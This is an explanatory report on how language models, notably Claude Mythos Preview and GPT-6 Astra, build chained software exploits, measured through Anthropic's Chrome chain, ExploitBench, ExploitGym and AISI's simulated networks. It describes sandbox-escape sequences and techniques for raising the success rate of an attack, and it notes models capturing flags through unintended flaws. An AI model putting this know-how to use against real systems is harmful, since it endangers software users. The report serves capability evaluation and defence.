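# How security training, code-reasoning training and expert-built harnesses let language models chain software vulnerabilities

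## What it means to chain vulnerabilities, and what goes into a model that can

Large language models are programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on large amounts of text and computer code. With further training they can write software and find and repair mistakes in it, which is useful to attackers as well as maintainers. By 2026 the strongest models could also link several flaws in one program into a single working attack. General training, training on security material, the software experts build around a model, the money spent running it and the people directing it can all contribute to such an attack. How much each contributes matters for judging risk, because different people control them. For example, only a model's developer decides on its general training, but outsiders with access to the model can write their own software around it.

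### Flaws, exploits and the barriers between them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its designers meant to prevent. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* lists crashing a service, reading information, getting past a security check and running unauthorised commands as possible effects. An exploit is a program or an input, such as a web page or a network message, that uses a vulnerability to cause one of these effects.

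Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate jobs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that most earlier tests of language models asked only for a "proof-of-concept", which shows that a bug is real and reachable but not that an attacker could do harm with it. (News reports often use the same phrase for a finished exploit that ends harmlessly, which is much harder to produce.) Getting from a proof-of-concept to an exploit mostly involves building primitives, which are small, reusable capabilities gained from a flaw, such as reading memory that should be out of reach. Many serious flaws in browsers and operating systems involve memory, where a running program keeps its data and the addresses of its own instructions. Corrupting memory at random usually just crashes the program, but an attacker who can turn the crash into a reliable way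 to read or write at a chosen location can use that ability in the next steps of an attack.

Security researchers also sort flaws by who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to whoever wrote the software or is responsible for fixing it (Fortune, 2026). An n-day is already public, usually with a fix, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed that fix. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes such a case. The target was an outdated build of Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome, and a product allegedly still shipped that build. In tests, a model must find a zero-day before exploiting it, whereas it can be given a description of an n-day and even the fix, as in ExploitBench, a test built on 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

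One flaw is rarely enough to compromise a modern browser or operating system, because developers expect flaws and build in defences. They add mitigations, which leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. A common one, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), puts a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it. Developers also build sandboxes, which isolate the code inside them from the rest of the system. An attacker may control everything inside a sandbox and still be unable to open a file or start another program. Chrome has one sandbox inside another. The inner one isolates the memory that a page's scripts use, and the outer one contains the whole renderer, the process that draws the page. A separate browser process with greater privileges handles operations that the renderer is not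 allowed to perform.

An earlier experiment on the Firefox browser shows why these layers matter. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote exploits that worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic accepted that Firefox's "defense in depth" would have blunted these exploits, but added that each was still a necessary component of a complete attack. A partial chain does little damage on its own, but an attacker who has one needs fewer additional exploits to complete the attack.

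### The Chrome chain of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's most advanced models can do, published five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) calls all five "attack chains". In the Chrome attack, which is the easiest to follow, somebody opens a malicious web page in an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac. Within seconds, and without another click, the Calculator app opens, a traditional and harmless way to show that an outsider's code is running on the machine.

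The exploit used four flaws to get from the web page to the Calculator, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The first was in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in web pages. It let the page corrupt V8's memory, which broke the rule that a script touches only its own data, but the damage was still confined to the inner sandbox. The second flaw let the exploit escape that sandbox. It also revealed enough about positions in memory to defeat ASLR in the renderer, as IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* explains. The exploit then controlled the renderer, which roughly means controlling one browser tab.

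The exploit was still confined by the outer sandbox. The third flaw was a race condition, an error that appears when a program handles operations in an unsafe order, in CacheStorage, a feature that keeps web content for later use. It let the compromised renderer read the privileged browser process's memory and learn its hidden layout, but not control the process. The fourth flaw was in Chrome's sign-in feature, FedCM, which kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. This gave the exploit control of the browser process and let it run code outside the sandbox.

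The steps had to happen in this order. An attacker who does not control the renderer cannot read the browser process, and without knowing that process's layout, the attacker can target little inside it. Choosing flaws that work together is therefore a task in itself. Anthropic says it reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google during this work, all critical or high in severity. Kumari reports that 13 of them were sandbox escapes and 21 could help take over the renderer, which leaves at least 28 in neither group.

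Anthropic uses the word "chain" loosely for the other four. The Safari attack switched off the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data, so a malicious page could read cookies and send requests to sites where the user was signed in. It never ran arbitrary code on the device. On Android, the model combined weaknesses in open-source components and in Google's closed software to copy photos from a locked phone in the attacker's physical possession. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* reports that the Linux attack used one flaw twice, first to learn the layout of memory and then to take over execution. The Windows attack used a single flaw to crash a server, without running code or taking data. If an exploit chain means several flaws or primitives used against one target, each making the next usable, then the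 Linux attack qualifies because it drew two primitives from one flaw, but the Windows crash does not.

Anthropic told every vendor about the flaws before publishing, and The Hacker News reports that all of them have been patched, with the Chrome flaws fixed by version 156, released on 20 October. Kumari, however, mentions fixes for "several" of the flaws, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix and had only Anthropic's word for it. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) adds that Linux distributors differ in how far they have adopted the fix, and that the public entry for the Windows flaw lists a different component from the one Anthropic named.

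Outsiders can check some of these claims. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of the 62 Chrome fixes. These credits are good evidence that the flaws were real and that Anthropic found them, but they don't show whether the exploit chain ran as described or how much of it the model built alone. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic mentions "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" without explaining what people did at each step. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, no one has documented an independent repetition of the tests, and outsiders can hardly attempt one while the model stays inside the company.

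### Chains against one target, and intrusions across a network

In writing on AI and security, "chaining" can also refer to a multi-step intrusion, which is a sequence of actions across several machines or accounts in a network, each depending on earlier ones. An intruder might enter through a neglected server, find a password there, use it to log in to a second machine and reach a database from that machine. Some of these steps, such as logging in with a stolen password, need no software flaw at all. The hard part of an intrusion is exploring an unfamiliar network and keeping track of what each discovery makes possible, whereas an exploit chain requires exact knowledge of how one program works internally. A whole exploit chain may also serve as a single step of an intrusion. The common phrase "kill chain" adds to the confusion because it refers to the stages of an intrusion.

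Progress in attacking networks has not meant equal progress in developing exploits, such as those for browsers. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that language models with no special training in security could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines if they had a purpose-built toolkit. Yet Cheng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write that eight months later, in February 2026, the strongest models could barely develop exploits even in simulated settings with most defences off.

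Researchers therefore test the two abilities separately. For intrusions, they use a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attempt the whole sequence without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has two ranges. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, was the first model to complete both from end to end. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a smaller, constructed security puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Because the flag is either right or wrong, a program can mark thousands of attempts, which makes CTFs convenient for training as well as testing.

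### The ingredients, in the order in which they are added

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection that typically includes source code, technical manuals and published accounts of old vulnerabilities. It begins to gain broad knowledge of how software works and fails, but at this stage it mostly continues documents and does not reliably carry out tasks.

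Developers then train the model on general coding and reasoning tasks, such as writing and repairing programs, solving mathematical problems and working through long tasks with tools. They would do this for commercial reasons anyway, and it may produce attack skill even though that isn't its aim. *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements.

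Domain fine-tuning further trains a finished model on material from one field, in this case security. The material may be explanations of vulnerability types or worked solutions to CTFs, and the model learns to produce similar text. The supply of worked solutions is limited because each one has to exist before the model can imitate it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes that limit. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This requires only a reliable verifier, not written solutions, and the model may find methods that no example contained. Security offers many such checks, such as whether a flag is correct or whether an exploit started the forbidden program.

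The training described so far changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in, without changing its weights. Without a harness, a model can only propose a command. The harness runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next step.

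Harnesses range from simple to elaborate. In the tests of Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in April 2026, Help Net Security reports, the researchers put the target's code in an isolated container, prompted the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and use a debugger. For the October attacks, according to Punto Informatico, the researchers used a platform that ran many agents in parallel. Some agents read code while others looked for a route to protected data or a way around the program's restrictions, and the model had tools to reconstruct how the software works when the source code was not available. Both the model and the harness changed between April and October, so the difference between the two sets of results cannot be attributed to either. Outsiders also have harnesses, since anyone can download agent frameworks that automate each step of an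 intrusion, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

The computing budget determines how many attempts a model gets and how long each can last. In the April tests, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD over roughly 1,000 runs, at a total cost below $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. Repeated attempts can make even a rare success likely. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Somebody must still recognise the success among the failures, so a large budget is much more useful with a verifier.

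The last factor is human expertise, which is usually involved from the start. Experts pick the target, set up the test environment, notice when the model is pursuing a dead end and sometimes supply an idea it lacks. Their contribution is the hardest to measure because reports seldom record it. Even a run described as having "little human involvement" may depend on specialists who chose a promising target and built the platform beforehand.

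To measure what one ingredient contributes, researchers compare a model that has it with the "starting model", which is the model before that ingredient is added. In a study of fine-tuning, the starting model might be a general assistant with no special security training. In a study of harnesses, it might be that same assistant after fine-tuning, so any gain from the harness adds to what fine-tuning had already contributed. The term "starting model" is clearer than "base model", which has two meanings. People who train models use "base model" for one that has only been pre-trained, while others use it for whatever model underlies a product or harness, which may be a finished assistant with a good deal of security training. A claim that an addition doubled the base model's score can therefore describe two quite different experiments.

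## Why a chain is harder than a single flaw, and how progress along it is measured

A chain fails if any step fails, so completing a chain takes far more reliability than completing a single step. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges from the UK's AI Security Institute. It completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in only three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some tests of chaining record the stage at which a model stops, while others record only whether it reaches the end.

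### The arithmetic of a chain

If an attacker has the same probability p of succeeding at each of an attack's n steps, independently of the other steps, the probability of completing the whole attack is p^n. Two useful example values of n are four, the number of flaws used in the October attack on Chrome, and 32, the number of steps in AISI's simulated attack.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 4 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
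|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 3% |
| 0.97 | 89% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on single steps rises from 90 to 99 per cent becomes about 21 times as likely to complete a chain of 32 steps. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete a chain.

Retrying has the same effect as a better model, provided the attacker can tell when a step has failed. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so a success rate of 0.90 becomes 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. Over 32 steps, one retry per step raises the chance of success from 3 to 72 per cent and adds only about three attempts to the whole run. An attacker who could only restart from the beginning would need about 37 full runs to have the same chance. Without a check, retrying helps little, because an attacker who mistakes a failure for a success goes on to the next step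 without the result it depends on.

In practice, the steps in a chain are neither equally hard nor independent. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on the other range in six out of ten attempts, and the seven-step attack in three out of ten. If all steps within a range were equally hard, those results would imply a success rate per step of about 98 per cent in the long attack and 84 per cent in the short one. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and one or two hard steps can determine whether an attack succeeds.

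Failures also tend to repeat, because a model that lacks the necessary technique will probably fail again for the same reason, while one that was only unlucky may succeed on the second attempt. Successes can be linked too, since a password or a memory address found early may make several later steps easier. A more general formula allows for this by calculating the chance of completing a chain as the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, times the chance of the third given that the first two succeeded, and so on. Using it requires a test that records how far each attempt got.

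### Scores that depend on the number of attempts

Many published scores give a model several attempts at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate

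pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs, for example, give a pass@1 of 30 per cent and a pass@3 of 1 − 35/120, or 71 per cent.

Researchers calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results, because averaging the success rates first can be badly misleading. If a model always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50 per cent, and putting that average into the first formula with k = 10 gives 99.9 per cent. The true pass@10 is still 50 per cent, because more attempts don't help with the tasks the model cannot solve.

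How much a high pass@k matters depends on the attack. An attacker developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can fail a hundred times unnoticed and then use the version that works. In a live network, each failure may alert a defender, so pass@1 is more relevant.

### ExploitBench and the stages of a single exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 capabilities to show where a model stops. Its 41 tasks use known, patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each task, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and a set of debugging tools, but no exploit. V8's inner sandbox, ASLR and the other defences stay switched on, as they are in the browser people use. Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley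 limited turns because a limit on time or money would have penalised models from slow or expensive providers.

The 16 capabilities form five tiers:

- reaching the code that the patch changed;
- triggering the flaw, so that the vulnerable version misbehaves and the fixed one does not;
- building primitives inside V8's sandbox, such as reading and writing at chosen places within it;
- building primitives that work outside the sandbox, including leaks of memory addresses that defeat ASLR;
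- taking control of what the program executes next, and finally running code of the attacker's choice.

A program checks every capability, with no human or second model as judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there and checks that the exploit returns it. It repeats the test three times with the memory arranged differently and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. This prevents a model from earning credit by copying an address from an earlier run or a published exploit. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses of this kind, and none earned credit.

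Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview and eight models that were publicly available at the time. They ran each model three times per flaw in the same simple harness. The table's last column is a pass@3 result, meaning it counts a flaw if any of the three runs reached the tier.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside it | Ran its own code |
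|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine models could reach the code, which mostly involves reading the patch. Three of the public models never built a primitive and GLM 5.1 seldom did, while the four strongest built them inside the sandbox but got no further. GPT-5.5 was the only partial exception. It got outside the sandbox on two flaws (one, according to part of Lee and Brumley's text), and on one of them it took control of execution but did not manage to run its own code. It completed that exploit only in a separate test with its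 maker's harness.

The more general chain formula fits these results well. Mythos Preview triggered 90 per cent of the flaws, built primitives inside the sandbox for 95 per cent of those, got outside it for 60 per cent of those and ran its own code for 86 per cent of the remainder. Multiplying these rates gives 44 per cent, or 18 of the 41 flaws. For GPT-5.5 the first three rates were 66, 48 and 15 per cent. Getting out of the sandbox was Mythos Preview's weakest step, and it stopped GPT-5.5 on 11 of the 13 flaws for which it had built primitives inside. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws for which it had already got out of the sandbox. For another 14 flaws, it built primitives inside the sandbox and got no further.

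Lee and Brumley think the public models would not have succeeded with more time, because failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. That is reasonable evidence, though a model may also stop early because it wrongly concludes that a flaw can't be exploited. Their second argument, that each stage takes about ten times as many turns as the last, doesn't match their own figures. In successful runs, Mythos Preview could read and write inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

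The weaker models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where the relevant code is fairly self-contained. They did much worse on flaws in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, because exploiting these requires working out how several stages of compilation interact. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. It typically succeeded in two out of three runs on the 18 flaws it fully exploited, so a single run would have produced a lower total.

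Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but took no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude trials and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Whoever ran them, the automatic grading makes it hard to inflate a score. Cheng and colleagues also give a higher figure, 21 of 41 flaws, which includes runs in which the harness coached the model.

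Newer models soon reached the maximum score. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 100 per cent. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard averages the share of the 16 capabilities a model shows in each run, rather than counting exploited flaws. Mythos Preview's early score was 9.55 out of 16, according to the news site The Decoder. That is 60 per cent, although the model had fully exploited only 44 per cent of the flaws. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78.0 per cent but describes the number as a share of completed challenges. A score in the seventies can therefore mean different things, but 100 per cent means full success by either definition.

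### ExploitGym and the share of flaws that become attacks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software and records only success or failure. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and libraries, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt to run unauthorised code and use it to fetch a hidden flag. Standard defences are off by default.

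An attempt counts as a success only if it captures the flag using the flaw supplied. A second model reads the record of the attempt to check that it did not use an easier flaw nearby instead. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on.

| Model | Captured the flag by any route | Succeeded with the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
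| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many of the intended flaws as Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. The gap widened when Wang and colleagues allowed extra time, up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. The defences stopped most of the exploits, including every one by the four weakest models, but Mythos Preview got past them in 29 per cent of the tasks it had solved.

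In 69 tasks, Mythos Preview captured the flag through a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually it had found a more useful flaw while studying the first, but occasionally a model concluded that the supplied flaw was unusable and searched for another. A maintainer can't use these results to judge how serious a particular flaw is. But an attacker can switch to any route that works, which is another reason why multiplying the probabilities of each step in one planned attack can underestimate the danger.

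A pass-or-fail score shows how many flaws a model can turn into working attacks, but not how close it came with the others. For example, Opus 4.7 had only seven successes and did worse than the older Opus 4.6, but this result understates its ability to develop exploits. Wang and colleagues found that it often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and in ExploitBench it built primitives inside the sandbox for 12 of 41 flaws. Those partial results would be useful to someone who could supply the missing step. ExploitGym also counts refusals as failures, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds.

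The two success rates also can't be compared directly. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185. ExploitBench supplies the patch and allows three runs, and its flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits. Many of ExploitGym's come from automated testing, which finds many crashes that are difficult or impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task, so the highest possible score is unknown.

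Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials here too. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say the prompts were identical for all models. A Claude model was the only judge of these two sets of results. When human experts checked a sample of 58 attempts, they found that the judge had been wrong twice, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. The total of 157 may therefore be slightly too high, but errors on this scale could not explain a tenfold difference.

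ExploitGym has remained a useful test of the strongest models for longer than ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5 per cent for Mythos Preview. If the conditions were the same, 42.4 per cent would be about 381 tasks.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", takes place in a simulated company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database by finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine milestones, so an unfinished run still shows how far the model got.

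The number of runs and the budget differ between models. AISI sets the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Runs with up to 100 million tokens | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 0 |
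| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 each | 0 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview, while The Decoder gives an earlier result of two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Two much older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had ten runs each with a tenth of the budget and did not finish either. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

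Ten runs are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap at least as large as three successes against six by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, where the first version had failed every time, which is better evidence that it had improved.

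The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, models with those averages would finish about 46 and 21 per cent of their runs. Mythos Preview finished 30 per cent and Opus 4.6 finished none. Chance could explain both differences, but they would also be expected if some of the later steps were unusually hard.

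On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with no intentional route for the attacker to find, unlike "The Last Ones", and with a security design that had been reviewed. The model has to take over the research section of a fictional company that uses protected administrator workstations, encrypted internal traffic and automatic malware protection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and a technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

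Twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 74 per cent unlikely. Even at that rate, a model would need to complete each step of a 32-step attack 99 per cent of the time on average, counting steps it got right only after a retry. The models had plenty of time to correct mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

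An important flaw in the result is that a network misconfiguration let the models skip the intended first stage of the chain. AISI had meant them to break into an outer machine before reaching protected internal services, but they could reach those services directly, although they still had no passwords.

### What the tests supply, and what they leave out

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both begin after somebody has found the flaw, so neither measures a model's ability to find a zero-day. ExploitBench gives the model even more help, because the patch it supplies often comes with a small test that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley accept that this makes the lowest tiers too easy and concentrate on the higher ones.

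Each ExploitBench task also contains only one flaw. The model links primitives from that flaw, which is a kind of chain, but it never has to select several flaws that work together. It gets full marks for controlling V8's whole process, which the October attack on Chrome achieved with two of its four flaws. Lee and Brumley also do not test whether an exploit would work on a different version of the browser or escape detection by security software.

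Memorisation is harder to rule out because the flaws are public, and detailed accounts of some may have been in the models' training data. The random checks in ExploitBench stop a model from passing by using copied addresses, but it could still remember the general method for a particular flaw, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have excluded this. At least one success is hard to explain by memory, because GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw in ExploitGym that became known only after the model's training data ended, although it could not do so with the defences on.

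A stronger reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the original ExploitBench but 39.0 per cent on a newer version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Separating these effects would require comparing scores on old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

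None of the three tests includes people trying to stop the attack. In AISI's earlier ranges, a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work properly in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British organisations on security, cautioned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

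Models may be improving more slowly at evading detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate tasks. Average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while success in evasion rose from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into the company's fully hardened targets.

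## General training on code and reasoning

If general training in programming also teaches models to attack software, they will keep getting better at it as companies improve them for ordinary commercial use, even at a company that never gives a model a security task. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview became good at developing exploits in roughly this way. This is plausible because programming and exploitation have a lot in common, but the published evidence supports only part of the claim.

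### Learning from tests

After pre-training, a model writes code that resembles the code it was trained on, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model further by rewarding code that works. Programming suits this method because programmers already write automated tests, which run software and check the result.

Companies rarely publish the details of how they train their strongest models. One well-known method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2024. It repeats four steps:

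1. The model attempts the same task several times. The task might be a bug report together with the faulty code. The attempts differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts in the group.
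4. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts which beat the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, it is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six of the eight pass, each success gets only 0.58. A success on a task that the model usually fails therefore changes the model more than a routine one.

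In step 4, the program adjusts the weights to increase the sum of A_i × log π(o_i), where π(o_i) is the probability the model assigns to attempt i. It also limits how far one round can change these probabilities, so that a few lucky attempts don't distort the model. Every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, A_i, so a successful attempt also reinforces its own wasted steps. This mostly evens out over many attempts, because wasted steps also appear in failed ones.

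If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. If each of the G attempts in a group succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group contains both passes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 90 per cent if p is 25 per cent, but only 8 per cent if p is 1 per cent. The method therefore depends on the model already being able to solve a task occasionally. As the model improves, it begins to learn from tasks that it previously had almost no chance of solving.

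### What programming and exploitation have in common

A programmer explaining a crash and an attacker looking for a flaw both have to keep track of a program's state, meaning the values it holds at each moment and what the next instruction will do to them. Understanding the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD requires this kind of tracking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenBSD checked the end of a range of numbers in incoming network data but not the start. This was normally harmless, but an extreme starting value made the arithmetic overflow, and OpenBSD treated one number as both below one limit and above another. The program then reached code that should have been unreachable, and the machine crashed.

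Debugging also involves forming hypotheses and testing them. In Anthropic's April searches, Mythos Preview ran the target program to test hypotheses about where a flaw might be, sometimes adding its own debugging code. Training on programming tasks rewards this kind of checking, because an attempt that stops at the first plausible explanation will often fail the task's tests.

A model trained on long programming tasks learns to keep following a plan and to remember what each intermediate result makes possible. One of Mythos Preview's Linux exploits used two flaws that developers had already fixed. The first only let the model read the kernel's memory, which isn't enough to take over a machine. The model used what it read to locate certain kernel data, then used the second flaw to redirect execution and gain full administrator rights. According to Carlini and colleagues, this took less than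 a day and cost less than $2,000.

Ordinary programming tests don't teach everything an attacker needs, though. They reward code that works as intended, whereas many exploits depend on what happens in memory after a program goes wrong. Attackers also use known techniques to turn memory errors into control of a program. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview relied on such techniques, even though the flaws were new, and they credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". A model is more likely to get that knowledge from text than from passing programming tests.

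### Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not "explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its security skills, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They show how large the change was by comparing the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to develop an exploit by itself.

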